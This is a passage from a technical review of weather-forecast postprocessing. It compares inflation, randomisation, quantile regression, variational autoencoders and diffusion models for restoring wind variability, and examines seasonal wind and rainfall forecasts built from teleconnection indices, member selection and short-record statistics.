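Suppose five past weeks had almost the same height map, and the wind at a site averaged 6, 7, 8, 10 and 14 m/s in those weeks. A regression fitted to them returns the mean, 9 m/s, every time the map recurs. If all ten ensemble members predict this map, all ten regressed winds are 9 m/s, and the ensemble does not show that 6 or 14 m/s is possible.

In general, the regressed wind has only a fraction $\rho^2$ of the original wind's variance. With $\rho = 0.66$ this is 44%, so a standard deviation of 2 m/s shrinks to 1.3 m/s. The regression fit causes this loss, which affects every ensemble member at every lead time.

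The direct forecast does not lose variability in this way. Tian and colleagues compared individual ECMWF hindcast maps with the reanalysis, using an index that separates a map's average, its variability and the arrangement of its features. Over six weeks the average and the variability hardly changed, but the arrangement became much less accurate.

Lost variance alone can explain most of the drop in spread-skill ratio from 0.92 for the direct hindcasts to 0.68 for those regressed with the neural network and 0.55 for those regressed with linear regression. In the running example, where the mean of a large ensemble has a correlation of 0.5 with the true height, the regressed members have a variance of $0.44 \times 0.75 = 0.33$, and the mean of ten members has a squared error of 0.92. The expected ratio is therefore $\sqrt{0.33/0.92} = 0.60$. With the network's $\rho$ of 0.72, the expected ratio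 is 0.65.

### Inflation and randomisation

Klein and colleagues noticed in 1959 that regression forecasts extremes less often than they occur. They suggested a remedy called inflation, which multiplies the regressed anomalies by a constant so that their variance matches the observed variance. With $\rho = 0.66$ the constant is $1/0.66 = 1.5$. If regression on the height map forecasts 10 m/s at a site that averages 8 m/s, inflation raises the forecast to 11 m/s.

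Von Storch (1999), in *On the Use of "Inflation" in Statistical Downscaling*, gave two reasons to reject the method. Inflation assumes that the large-scale flow determines all local variation, although very similar weather maps can bring quite different local weather. It also enlarges the error. If predictor and predictand both have a variance of 1, and the regression slope is $a$, the squared error of plain regression is the residual variance $s^2 = 1-a^2$. For the inflated estimate it is

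$$(1-a)^2 + s^2 .$$

Von Storch recommended randomisation instead, which keeps the regressed value and adds random noise with the same variance as the residual. The table compares the methods using observed heights, a wind standard deviation of 2 m/s and $\rho = 0.66$.

| Estimate | Standard deviation, m/s | Squared error, (m/s)² | CRPS, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatological average | 0.00 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
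| Plain regression | 1.32 | 2.26 | 1.20 |
| Inflated regression | 2.00 | 2.72 | 1.32 |
| One randomised series | 2.00 | 4.52 | 1.70 |
| Ensemble of 20 randomised series | 2.00 for each member | 2.37 for the mean | 0.89 |

Inflation raises the squared error by a fifth. A single randomised series has a much larger error, exceeding even that of the climatological average, because its noise is unrelated to the noise in the real wind and the squared error includes both. Von Storch applied the squared-error argument only to inflation, but by that argument alone, inflation would be better than a single randomised series.

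Randomisation works better when the forecaster draws many series. Their mean is almost the same as the plain regression forecast, and their spread represents the uncertainty that remains once the height map is known, which lowers the CRPS from 1.20 to 0.89. The plain regression is therefore the better choice for a user who needs only one number, and the randomised ensemble for one who needs probabilities.

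### The case for inflation

The US National Weather Service has deliberately inflated its wind forecasts. Wiedenfeld (2005), in *Localized Aviation MOS Program (LAMP)*, describes guidance for airports up to 25 hours ahead. Inflation increased the mean absolute error, but it brought the number of forecasts in each wind-speed category closer to the number of observations. McAloon, in *GFS-Based MOS Wind, Temperature, and Dewpoint Temperature Guidance for Marine Locations*, reports the same trade-off for buoys and coastal stations, where inflation increased the error but produced more forecasts of strong wind. Both systems need a check after inflation because it can make the forecast speed of a light wind negative.

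Inflation adds little error when forecasts are good. If the regressed forecast has a correlation of $R$ with the wind, inflation multiplies the squared error by $2/(1+R)$. For a correlation of 0.83, typical of corrected gust forecasts less than a day ahead, the error grows by 9%. For a correlation of 0.33, as in the running example three weeks ahead, it grows by 50%, which makes it a third larger than the error of climatology. An inflated forecast beats climatology only if its correlation exceeds 0.5.

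A forecaster who wants to warn of strong wind can do better by stating its probability. In *Reply to "Comment on 'Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling'"*, Maraun compared the two approaches in 100,000 simulated cases. The event was a value above the 95th percentile. Forecasts were evaluated with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). The table gives the skill relative to climatology.

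| Correlation of predictor and predictand | Regressed average | Inflated value | Full probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.61 | 0.07 |

Inflation catches more of the extremes, but it also predicts many that do not happen. It has the lowest skill in every row, and its disadvantage is greatest when the predictor is weak.

When a forecast covers several places, inflation can also make their values rise and fall together too closely. Maraun (2013), in *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling*, studied 20 rain gauges in the Harz Mountains of Germany, all within one 25 km box of a climate model. Quantile mapping replaces each simulated value with the observed value of the same rank, which inflates the variance whenever a gauge varies more than the box. Because one simulated value determined all 20 estimates, the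 method put heavy rain at every gauge at once, whereas in reality some gauges stayed fairly dry while others had a downpour. The method overestimated the most extreme area averages by about 30%.

Gerd Bürger is the main defender of inflation in this debate. His *Expanded downscaling for generating local weather scenarios* (1996) introduced a more elaborate relative of inflation for ecosystem models, which need realistic day-to-day variation. Bürger later objected that Maraun's criticism treats local trends as if they had to follow large-scale ones, denied that inflation distorts trends, and argued against randomisation. Maraun answered that a regression can give each place its own slope and so its own trend, and that inflation then multiplies this trend by a factor that depends only on the unexplained variance. With $\rho = 0.66$, inflation would turn a real strengthening of 0.2 m/s per decade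 into 0.3 m/s per decade. Maraun is right about any trend that the predictor carries, but neither inflation nor randomisation helps with a local trend that has other causes.

Nobody had compared the methods directly when von Storch wrote. Burger and Chen (2005), in *Regression-based downscaling of spatial variability for hydrologic applications*, fed temperature and precipitation from randomisation, inflation and expanded downscaling into a river model for two German basins. The results were mixed, and the timing of the weather mattered at least as much as its spatial pattern, so noise with the right variance is not enough for every use. Von Storch had allowed for this, noting that the noise need not be independent between places or days and that its variance could depend on the weather pattern.

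### Independent noise at every grid point

Tian and colleagues used the simplest form of randomisation when they added noise to their regressed members. They drew the noise from a normal distribution fitted to the residuals of the training data, separately at every grid point. The spread-skill ratio rose to 0.84 for both the linear regression and the network.

The added noise was probably too weak. For linear regression, it raised the square of the ratio from 0.30 to 0.71, a gain of about 0.4, whereas the variance that height leaves unexplained should have added about 0.6. Overfitting is a likely reason, because it makes the residuals in the training winters smaller than the errors in new winters. Residuals from winters left out of the fit would give a better estimate of the unexplained variance.

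A more serious problem is that the noise has no spatial structure. If a storm makes the wind in Denmark stronger than predicted from the height map, it usually does the same in northern Germany, but independent noise can raise the wind in one grid box by 2 m/s and lower it in the next by as much.

### Three ways to learn the missing variation

In a follow-up published in October 2025, Tian and colleagues compared independent noise with three methods that learn the distribution of the wind from the data. All four use the same basic network, take Z500 as the only predictor, and train on winter data from ERA5. They tested the methods on ten-member ECMWF hindcasts, retrieved for December 2015 to March 2021.

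Quantile regression estimates several points of the distribution at once, here the 5%, 15%, and so on up to the 95% quantile. The training penalty for quantile $\tau$ is $\tau$ times the size of the error when the observation lies above the estimate, and $1-\tau$ times the size of the error when it lies below. For the 95% quantile, an observation 2 m/s above the estimate adds 1.9 to the penalty, and one 2 m/s below it adds 0.1. The total penalty is smallest when one observation in 20 exceeds the estimate. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the penalty is calculated separately at each grid point. Tian and colleagues use each quantile map as an ensemble member, so the 95% member has unusually strong wind everywhere at once.

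A variational autoencoder puts the randomness into a short list of hidden numbers. The network's encoder gives each number a mean and a standard deviation. The method draws random values from these distributions, and the decoder turns them into a wind map. Each new draw gives another map, and neighbouring winds vary together because each hidden number affects the whole map. Training minimises the map's squared error plus a penalty, with an adjustable weight, that keeps the hidden distributions close to a standard normal. As in ordinary regression, the squared error favours average maps, so the decoder's maps can vary too little.

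A diffusion model learns to remove noise from maps. During training, the method mixes a true wind map $Y_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$Y_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,Y_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon .$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over hundreds of steps. At $\alpha_t = 0.64$, the mixture is 0.8 times the wind map plus 0.6 times the noise. The network receives the mixture, the step number and the Z500 map, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a forecast, the method starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the forecast Z500 map. Different starting noise produces a different wind map. The network works on whole maps, so it can learn which winds occur together.

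### Results at single points and for whole maps

From week 3 onwards, the squared errors of all four methods were close to that of the calibrated direct forecast. Independent noise, quantile regression and diffusion also had a better CRPS than the direct forecast, although this comparison again involves different kinds of ensembles. The autoencoder had a worse CRPS in every week because its spread was much too small. Judged by these scores alone, independent noise would be as good a choice as diffusion.

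Tian and colleagues therefore added two tests of spatial structure, both for week 3. In one, they calculated the principal components of the ERA5 wind maps and rebuilt each forecast from an increasing number of these patterns, up to all 266. For most methods, skill levelled off at about the 20th pattern, which suggests that finer detail is unpredictable at this lead time. With independent noise, the spread was too small in the leading patterns, and the CRPS skill score kept rising, from 0.04 with 40 patterns to 0.06 with all 266.

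This happens because independent noise with the same strength at every grid point spreads its variance equally across the 266 patterns, so the first 20 together receive only 7.5%. Real wind residuals have far more of their variance in broad patterns. Tian and colleagues call the late rise in skill an artefact, which is true for a map. The owner of a single wind farm does benefit, however, because the distribution at one point depends on the total variance there, not on how that variance is divided among the patterns.

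The other test is the energy spectrum, which measures how much the wind varies at each wavelength along a line of latitude. Tian and colleagues express the mismatch with ERA5 as

$$1 - \frac{\text{forecast variance at this wavelength}}{\text{ERA5 variance at this wavelength}} ,$$

so 0 is ideal, 0.3 means that 30% of the variance is missing, and negative values mean too much variance.

| Method | CRPS against direct forecast, from week 3 | Spread | Variance by wavelength |
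|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Better | Somewhat too small | Too little at long wavelengths, too much at short ones |
| Quantile regression | Better | Somewhat too small | Too little |
| Variational autoencoder | Worse | Much too small | Too little |
| Diffusion model | Better | Somewhat too small | Close to ERA5 throughout |

The direct forecast itself had too much variance at the shorter wavelengths. Each regression method produced nearly the same spectrum from observed heights as from forecast heights, so the faults in the table come from the methods rather than from errors in the height forecast.

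The diffusion model's result is good but covers a limited range of wavelengths. The European grid is 19 points wide, which allows only nine wavelengths, the shortest a few hundred kilometres, so the test doesn't show whether the model produces realistic variation between two wind farms 50 km apart. A spectrum also contains no information about position, so moving a storm from Spain to Poland can leave the spectrum unchanged.

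Independent noise is also a weak benchmark for the diffusion model. Von Storch's version of randomisation allows correlated noise, which a forecaster could produce without a diffusion model by adding the complete residual map of a randomly chosen past winter week to the regressed map. The residuals at neighbouring points would then vary together as they did in that week. *Validation of spatial variability in downscaling results*, from the VALUE project, supports this idea. It finds that most perfect-prognosis methods have unrealistic spatial characteristics, except for one that models spatial dependence explicitly and analogue methods that reuse past weather at many sites together. The follow-up did not test correlated noise of this kind, so it remains unclear how much of the diffusion model's advantage requires a neural network. Computing time is a minor concern, since the diffusion model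 takes minutes and the simpler methods take seconds.

### Total wind power over a region

The operator of a national grid, unlike the operator of a single wind farm, has to account for spatial structure. Reserves must cover a shortfall in the country's total wind power, which depends on whether the wind drops everywhere at once. Tian and colleagues cite evidence that winds remain correlated over hundreds of kilometres, and that simultaneous peaks in neighbouring areas can overload the grid.

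In this example, weekly wind speed at each of 25 sites averages 8 m/s with a standard deviation of 2 m/s. All the sites respond in the same way to the height map, with $\rho = 0.66$, and the residuals of any two sites have a correlation of 0.5. The table shows how each method represents the 25-site average across many weeks with observed heights. The last column assumes normal distributions.

| Wind | Standard deviation at one site, m/s | Standard deviation of the regional average, m/s | Weeks with a regional average below 5 m/s |
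|---|---|---|---|
| Real wind | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.0% |
| Plain regression | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2% |
| Inflated regression | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.7% |
| Regression with independent noise | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3% |
| Regression with correlated noise | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.0% |

Independent noise corrects the variability at each site, but it almost cancels in the average over 25 sites. The grid operator would therefore expect a regional lull about once in 75 weeks, when one actually happens once in 25 weeks. Inflation makes the regional average vary too much, because it makes all sites rise and fall together. Quantile maps used as ensemble members have the same fault, since each member takes the same quantile at every site.

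The diffusion model should come closest to the last row, given its spectrum, but Tian and colleagues did not score regional totals. Calculating the CRPS of each country's average wind would test this directly and also show whether the calibration holds for the quantity a grid operator uses.

### Better probabilities from the same information

None of these methods can predict which way the wind will depart from the average for its height map, because neither noise nor further processing adds information to the Z500 forecast. This is why the four methods have such similar squared errors. Predicting part of that departure would require other predictors. Tian and colleagues tried sea surface temperature and the height of the 50 hPa surface, about 20 km up, in preliminary experiments and found minimal improvement.

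Restoring the variability still changes decisions. Suppose the wind farm operator from the running example is considering stopping turbines for maintenance in week 3, and the forecast for that week has an ensemble mean of 7 m/s. Without added noise, the regressed members have a standard deviation of 1.1 m/s, which implies a 0.4% chance that the week will average more than 10 m/s. With the missing variance restored, the standard deviation is 1.9 m/s and the chance is 5.6%. Climatology alone gives 16%, so a calm week is more likely than usual, but the plain regression understates the chance of strong wind by a factor of more than ten.

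A single week-3 map from a diffusion model can look as detailed as a map of real weather, so a user may expect the storms it shows to occur. In the running example, a single map has twice the squared error of the smooth average of many maps and does worse than climatology.

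## Forecast experiments for whole seasons

A seasonal forecast describes average conditions over the next few months. A wind farm operator could use one in November to estimate the coming winter's output. No model can predict individual storms that far ahead, but ocean temperature, sea ice, snow and soil moisture change slowly and make some circulation patterns more likely than others. In most seasonal experiments, researchers regress the average wind on a few numbers that describe these patterns. These forecasts beat the model's direct wind forecasts in some regions and seasons, but the tests cover so few winters that many of the gains could be due to chance.

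### Teleconnection indices

A teleconnection is a link between the weather in distant places. The main European example is the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), a pressure seesaw between Iceland and the Azores. Its index is a single number for each month or season. A positive value means a stronger pressure contrast than usual, which brings strong westerly winds and mild winters to northern Europe.

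The NAO describes only part of the circulation. Lledó, Cionni and colleagues (2020), in *Seasonal prediction of Euro-Atlantic teleconnections from multiple systems*, therefore use four indices. They approximate the Z500 anomaly at place $x$ in season $t$ as

$$Z'(t,x) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} I_i(t)\,P_i(x) + \text{residual} ,$$

where $P_i$ is a fixed map and $I_i$ is its index. The maps come from PCA of ERA5 heights, followed by a rotation that gives each pattern a simpler shape. Besides the NAO they are the East Atlantic, the East Atlantic/Western Russia and the Scandinavian pattern. In winter the NAO accounts for about a third of the variance in seasonal height over the North Atlantic and Europe, and all four patterns together account for 77%. In the other seasons the four account for about 65%.

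An index forecast is the area-weighted sum, over all grid points, of the predicted height anomaly multiplied by the pattern's value at that point. Lledó and colleagues calculated such forecasts for five European seasonal systems and the years 1993 to 2016. Every system's forecasts of the NAO and the Scandinavian pattern issued at the start of winter correlated positively with the outcome. Two systems still had significant correlations in forecasts issued in September. In summer, almost all systems predicted these two indices well up to three months ahead. Spring forecasts had skill only when issued just before the season, and autumn forecasts were the worst overall. Pooling all the systems gave results close to or better than those of the best single system, which differed from index to index.

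A full height map would be a poor predictor at this time scale because the regression would have too many coefficients to estimate from so few winters. Even a 40-year reanalysis provides only 40 winter averages, or eight for each coefficient in a regression on four indices.

### A correct index with the wrong weather

A seasonal model may predict the NAO correctly and still produce the wrong wind. Cionni compared the correlations between the four indices and the surface weather in ERA5 with those in ECMWF's winter forecasts, issued one month ahead. The correlations had similar spatial patterns but were generally stronger in ERA5, by up to 0.6 in some places. The other four forecast systems had similar errors.

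That comparison used ensemble means for the forecasts. Averaging should make the wind follow the index more closely than in the real atmosphere, because it removes most of the wind's random residual. In the running example's idealized ensemble, averaging 25 members raises the correlation between height and wind from 0.66 to 0.92. A correlation weaker than in ERA5 therefore suggests a fault in the models, unless some other predictable influence, such as sea temperature, also affects their wind.

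One possible cause is that a model puts the patterns in the wrong place. Walz, Donat and Leckebusch (2018), in *Large-scale drivers and seasonal predictability of extreme wind speeds*, examined 32 winters of forecasts from an older ECMWF system. Most of its pressure patterns extended further downstream than those in the reanalysis. The NAO was the main driver of extreme winds in the reanalysis, but other patterns were the main drivers in the model. Suppose a pattern brings strong wind to Denmark, but the model's version brings it to Poland. Even when the model predicts the pattern correctly, its direct forecast puts the windy winter in Poland. A regression fitted to observations corrects this by linking the pattern to wind in Denmark.

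*A Targeted Correction for Arctic Oscillation Biases in Seasonal Forecasts* describes the same fault for winter temperature in Eurasia. Most models in an Asia-Pacific ensemble misrepresent how the Arctic Oscillation, a hemisphere-wide pattern related to the NAO, affects this temperature. The proposed correction replaces the models' relationship between the Arctic Oscillation and temperature.

### The signal-to-noise paradox

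The size of the forecast index also needs attention. In a reliable ensemble, the mean, which contains the predictable signal, should correlate equally well with the truth and with a member left out of the average. For the winter NAO, ensemble means often correlate better with the truth than with the model's own members, a result researchers call the signal-to-noise paradox. Walz and colleagues cite a 2014 argument by Eade and colleagues that the UK Met Office's system, and perhaps others, therefore underestimates how predictable the climate is.

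Let each member's index have a variance of 1, and let $F$ be the mean of a very large ensemble, with standard deviation $s$. The correlation of $F$ with a single member is then also $s$. If $F$ has a correlation of $r$ with the true index, which also has a variance of 1, the best linear estimate of that index is

$$\hat X = \frac{r}{s}\,F .$$

In a reliable ensemble, $r = s$ and the forecast needs no rescaling. With $r = 0.5$ and $s = 0.2$, the forecaster should multiply the forecast by 2.5. The table shows the effect of this rescaling. The first three rows describe a winter in which the ensemble mean is one of its own standard deviations above normal. The last row gives the average squared error of a wind forecast made with the perfect-prognosis slope of 0.66.

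| | Raw ensemble | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the index | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the forecast distribution | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Chance of a positive index | 58% | 72% |
| Squared error of wind, relative to climatology | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Rescaling leaves the correlation unchanged but corrects a forecast that is closer to average than it needs to be. The forecasts for the winter of 2009/10 may have had this problem. All five systems in Lledó and colleagues' study predicted a negative NAO, but the observed index fell well below the range of their forecasts.

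MOS corrects this fault and the more familiar opposite one, in which the anomalies of the ensemble mean are too large, but perfect prognosis corrects neither.

A weak signal also makes ensemble size more important. With $r = 0.5$ and $s = 0.2$ for an unlimited ensemble, the mean of ten members has a correlation of 0.27 with the truth. The correlation rises to 0.41 with fifty members, and would rise to 0.46 with the 148 members of the five European systems together if they behaved like one large ensemble.

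The rescaling factor is uncertain because $r$ comes from a short record. If the true correlation were 0.2, there would be no paradox, but 24 winters would still give a correlation of 0.5 or more about 6% of the time. Testing several models on the same winters adds less evidence than it seems to, because they are all compared with the same outcomes. Rescaling too much can also increase the error. If the true correlation were 0.3, the squared error would be 0.92 for the raw index and 0.95 for the index multiplied by 2.5.

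### Wind forecasts from the circulation

Alonzo and colleagues used a more detailed predictor than four indices, the height-based index they had fitted to daily wind in France. They applied it to 48 ECMWF seasonal forecasts, issued on the first of every month from 2012 to 2015. For the first 15 days, the 90% intervals were almost always narrower than those of climatology. Much of this advantage was gone by one month. Over the whole season, only the forecasts corrected with EMOS stayed sharper than climatology, by about 10%.

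The 10% narrowing looks too good. If interval width is proportional to standard deviation, this narrowing implies that the forecasts explain about 17% of the variance in daily wind, a correlation of 0.42. Observed heights explained about 43% with the same method, so by the product rule the forecast index would need an average correlation of about 0.63 with the true index over three months. But the forecast is good for only the first two weeks, a sixth of that time, so some of the narrowing is probably overconfidence. EMOS may have contributed by giving each of the 41 members its own weight, which left 44 coefficients to fit from three years of forecasts.

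The calibration test could have exposed such overconfidence, but it used only lead times up to 30 days. Even at those lead times, the forecasts failed the test in north-eastern France, where their intervals were narrowest relative to climatology. Climatology failed in much the same area, so a change in the wind since the training years may also be responsible. Alonzo and colleagues did not report the seasonal forecasts' CRPS, a score that penalizes intervals that are too narrow.

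Ramon, Lledó and colleagues (2021), in *Local-scale wind speed features captured by seasonal forecasts*, regressed wind on the four teleconnection indices at 17 tall measurement towers and, with ERA5 as the reference, across Europe. With perfect prognosis, the regressed forecasts were at least as skillful as the models' own wind forecasts over most of Europe. A regression can also have separate coefficients for a mountain top and the valley beside it, which a seasonal model cannot distinguish. But few towers have long records, and one with ten winters of data would supply only two seasonal averages per coefficient.

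Cionni applied the same kind of regression to wind near the ground, using seasonal forecasts from five European centres for 1993 to 2018. The result is a regressed forecast because it contains no direct wind forecast, though both studies call it a hybrid forecast. The score was the ranked probability skill score, with the direct forecast as the reference.

| Season | Where the regressed wind forecast was better | Largest gain |
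|---|---|---|
| Winter | Northern Europe, in three of the five systems | 16% |
| Spring | Iberia in most systems, southern Europe in the German one | 20% |
| Summer | Small, irregular areas | Not stated |
| Autumn | A few spots in northern Europe | Not stated |

The last column contains the best values on the maps, which overstate what an operator can expect. The maps show only the places where regression improved the score, and Cionni gives neither an average over Europe nor the size of the losses. Cionni describes the wind improvements as modest and patchy, and the advantage over climatology generally had low statistical significance. Typical gains must therefore be well below 16% or 20%, and over large areas the regression did not improve the forecast or made it worse.

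Some evidence suggests that the gains are more than chance. They tended to occur where the observed indices explain much of the surface weather, especially in the German system, which had the best index forecasts one month ahead. The product rule predicts this pattern, whereas chance gains would not depend on how much the indices explain or how well they are forecast. The results for extreme seasons are weaker evidence. Regression improved the Brier score by more than 20% in some regions for seasons in the top or bottom tenth, but a record of 25 or 26 years contains only two or three seasons in each tenth.

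A regression can also replace just the part of a forecast that the model gets wrong. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the East China Winter 10 m wind speed forecast skill*, divided eastern China into three zones. Wind forecasts were good in the north and south, where wind closely follows large-scale patterns that the models predict well, and poor in the centre, where local influences complicate that relationship. Rebuilding the leading wind pattern with a regression, while keeping the second and third patterns from the model, substantially raised the correlation in the central zone. This method, unlike a complete replacement, keeps whatever skill the direct forecast has in the other patterns.

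### Selecting ensemble members

The German weather service uses a prediction of the circulation in a different way:

1. Predict the coming season's pressure indices statistically, from sea surface temperatures over the previous six months.
2. Calculate the same indices for each of the 30 members of the seasonal forecast.
3. Keep the roughly ten members that are closest to the statistical prediction.
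4. Use the wind, temperature and rainfall of those members as the forecast.

Here statistical methods forecast the flow and the weather model converts that forecast into wind, the reverse of their usual roles. The method therefore suits a weather model that predicts the indices badly but links them realistically to the weather. An earlier paper, *Seasonal Forecasts of Winter Temperature Improved by Higher-Order Modes*, extended the selection from the NAO to the other three patterns.

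*Seasonal forecasts of 100m wind and solar radiation for Germany* (Wandel, Paxian and colleagues, 2025) tested the selection on forecasts issued in November for 30 winters. The table gives the skill for average winter wind in northern Germany.

| Score | All 30 members | Ten selected members |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.2–0.4 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Mean squared error skill score | 0.1–0.2 | 0.4–0.5 |
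| Ranked probability skill score | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.3 |

These are the largest gains in any of the seasonal wind experiments. If they are real, they matter to the operator, because a forecast with a correlation of 0.3 puts a winter on the correct side of normal 60% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.6 does so 70% of the time. Wandel and colleagues warn that the selected members have a smaller spread and may miss the observed value. They also found that pooling 80 members from three models gave about the same skill as a single model, so extra members alone did not produce a comparable improvement.

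Dalelane, Paxian and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Teleconnections and their Application to the Postprocessing of Climate Predictions*, refined the selection of members by using pressure patterns designed to predict a particular variable. Their method, partial least squares, finds the patterns in pressure and in German temperature or rainfall that vary together most strongly. Replacing two ordinary PCA indices with two targeted ones raised the share of variance explained from 78% to 82% for winter temperature and from 29% to 64% for winter rainfall. Selecting members with the temperature patterns also improved forecasts of wind at 100 metres for most start dates, particularly November, but gave little or no gain for some start dates and lead times.

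Slides from IEA Wind (2025), an international research programme on wind energy, describe a related way to select members for forecasts several years ahead. The method keeps the 30 of 76 members that agree best with recent observations and with a seasonal forecast. It then predicts the wind by regression, because direct wind forecasts have low skill that far ahead.

### Rainfall forecasts from pressure and ocean temperature

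Researchers developed many of these methods for rainfall, which models also predict less well than the circulation. Landman and Goddard (2002), in *Statistical Recalibration of GCM Forecasts over Southern Africa Using Model Output Statistics*, predicted rainfall for December to February. After screening several forecast fields, they chose the height of the 850 hPa surface as the only predictor. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pairs of patterns in two fields that correlate most strongly, and trained it on the model's past output. The regression forecasts were more accurate than the model's direct rainfall forecasts.

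Schepen, Wang and Robertson combined both kinds of forecast for Australia in *Seasonal Forecasts of Australian Rainfall through Calibration and Bridging of Coupled GCM Outputs* (2014). Calibration regresses observed rainfall on the model's rainfall forecast. Bridging regresses it on the model's forecast of a climate index, such as sea temperature in the part of the Pacific where El Niño develops. Merging then averages the two forecast distributions:

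$$p(y) = w\,p_{\text{cal}}(y) + (1-w)\,p_{\text{bridge}}(y) .$$

The weight $w$ depends on how well each forecast has done in the past. If calibration gives a 40% chance of a wet season and has a weight of $w = 0.3$, and bridging gives 60%, the merged chance is 54%. The merged forecast is a hybrid in the full sense, and where bridging has no skill, a well-estimated weight makes it rely mostly on calibration.

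Strazzo and colleagues (2019) applied the method to North American temperature and precipitation in *Application of a Hybrid Statistical–Dynamical System to Seasonal Prediction*. The US Climate Prediction Center has since used it as one of the tools for its seasonal outlooks. Operational use shows that forecasters find the method helpful, but not how much skill bridging adds.

The German experiments do measure the effect of regression on rainfall. Dalelane and colleagues selected ensemble members, then compared two rainfall forecasts, one using the members' own rainfall and the other using regression on their pressure patterns. The table gives the mean squared error skill score over Germany, averaged over all start months and lead times.

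| Patterns used to select members | Members' own rainfall | Rainfall regressed on their pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature patterns | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Rainfall patterns | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Both | −0.02 | 0.14 |

Regression adds 0.10 to 0.15 in every row. Both columns use the same members, so the regression must be converting pressure into rainfall better than the model does, or predicting less exaggerated anomalies, which also lowers the squared error. The correlations would distinguish between these two explanations.

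Barnston and Tippett (2017) made that separation on a much larger scale in *Do Statistical Pattern Corrections Improve Seasonal Climate Predictions*. They used canonical correlation analysis to correct North American models' forecasts of temperature and precipitation around the world. The squared error fell sharply because the models had systematic errors in the average and size of their anomalies. The correlation hardly improved for most regions, seasons and lead times, with the main exception being October to December rainfall in Indonesia and eastern Africa. A simple local rescaling, which uses no spatial patterns, would have achieved most of the improvement.

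Barnston and Tippett offered two explanations. The models may already place large-scale anomalies fairly well, or the record may be too short to identify placement errors. Pattern corrections have helped in other cases. In *Using redundancy analysis to improve dynamical seasonal mean 500 hPa geopotential forecasts*, Wang and Zwiers (2001) found that RDA improved a Canadian model's forecasts of Z500 itself in years left out of the fit. That model was much older, and Barnston and Tippett found that weaker models tended to benefit more.

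### What 24 winters can show

For a correlation near zero, the standard error over $n$ independent winters is about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.21 for 24 winters. A regressed forecast with a measured correlation of 0.33 over 24 winters therefore has a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.65, so it could be useless or excellent. An 80% chance of showing that a true correlation of 0.33 is above zero requires about 56 winters.

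Lledó and colleagues used 38 years of ECMWF forecasts to show how much skill estimates depend on the years sampled. They drew 25 of the years at random, 10,000 times, and recalculated the skill of each index. The correlations varied by more than 0.5 and the ranked probability skill scores by more than 0.2. The draws overlap heavily, so separate 25-year periods would differ even more. Cionni's largest wind gains, 16% and 20%, are no larger than this range in skill scores, although they are measured against a different reference forecast.

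Comparing two forecasts is easier in one respect, because both are tested on the same winters and some of the chance error cancels. But the differences of interest are small. Suppose the direct forecast has a correlation of 0.30 with the wind, the regressed forecast has 0.35, and the two forecasts correlate at 0.8 with each other. Over 24 winters, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.12. It would take more than 500 winters for the difference to equal two standard errors.

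A map with thousands of grid points does not solve this, because a strong NAO affects much of northern Europe at once, and one lucky forecast can improve the score across the whole region. More independent evidence comes from longer hindcasts, or from testing the same method in parts of the world with different weather.

### Predictors chosen on the test years

Small samples are especially misleading when researchers try many predictors and report the best. Over 24 winters, an unrelated predictor typically has a correlation of about 0.2 with the wind by chance, positive or negative. The strongest of ten such predictors has, on average, a correlation of almost 0.4, which is higher than the 0.33 of the genuine forecast in the running example.

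Leaving each winter out in turn while fitting the coefficients does not prevent this if the researcher has already chosen the predictor using all the winters. For each winter left out, the researcher has to choose the predictor, define its pattern and fit the coefficients again, using only the other winters. Barnston and Tippett warn that without such care, tests can grossly overestimate the benefit of statistical corrections.

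The risk depends on how the patterns are made. Cionni refitted the regression coefficients without the test year but took the four patterns from all the years. This is a minor problem, because PCA of the height field does not use the wind. Dalelane and colleagues fitted their targeted patterns, which do use the predictand, to data from 1951 to 2020 and tested the forecasts on 1990 to 2020. They describe no step that excludes the test year from the patterns. Information from the test years probably does not explain all of the rise from 29% to 64% for winter rainfall. If the pressure field contained 15 independent patterns, regressing pure noise on all of them would explain about 22% of the variance in 70 years of data, which is less than that rise.

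The skill of the statistical index forecasts is harder to believe. For forecasts issued in December, the table gives the correlation between the predicted and observed index of the leading pressure pattern.

| Season | All members | Selected members |
|---|---|---|
| December–February | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| January–March | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| February–April | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| March–May | 0.01 | 0.79 |

The selected members get their skill from the prediction based on ocean temperature, which according to the table is almost as good for spring as for the season that has already begun. None of the five systems that Lledó and colleagues tested had much skill at predicting spring indices more than a month or so ahead. Ocean temperature may contain information that the models fail to use, but the table would look the same if the prediction had indirectly used the test years. Wandel and colleagues' wind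 results depend on the same kind of prediction. Dalelane and colleagues planned for the service to publish temperature and rainfall forecasts based on the new selection from autumn 2025, and these cannot use information from the future. Testing the method this way will be slow, however, because distinguishing a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.3 with an 80% chance of success takes about 45 winters.

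### Relationships that change

A longer training record reduces sampling error only if the relationship between circulation and local weather stays the same. Vos, Huybers and Tziperman (2026), in *Climate change alters teleconnections*, found that human-caused warming has changed how some ocean patterns affect regional temperatures. Between 1960–1990 and 1990–2020, the effects of El Niño, the Indian Ocean Dipole (a seesaw in sea temperature across that ocean) and the Pacific Decadal Oscillation (a slower variation in the Pacific) changed robustly. They do not highlight the NAO, so their result is a more direct reason for caution about bridging forecasts based on El Niño than about forecasts of European wind.

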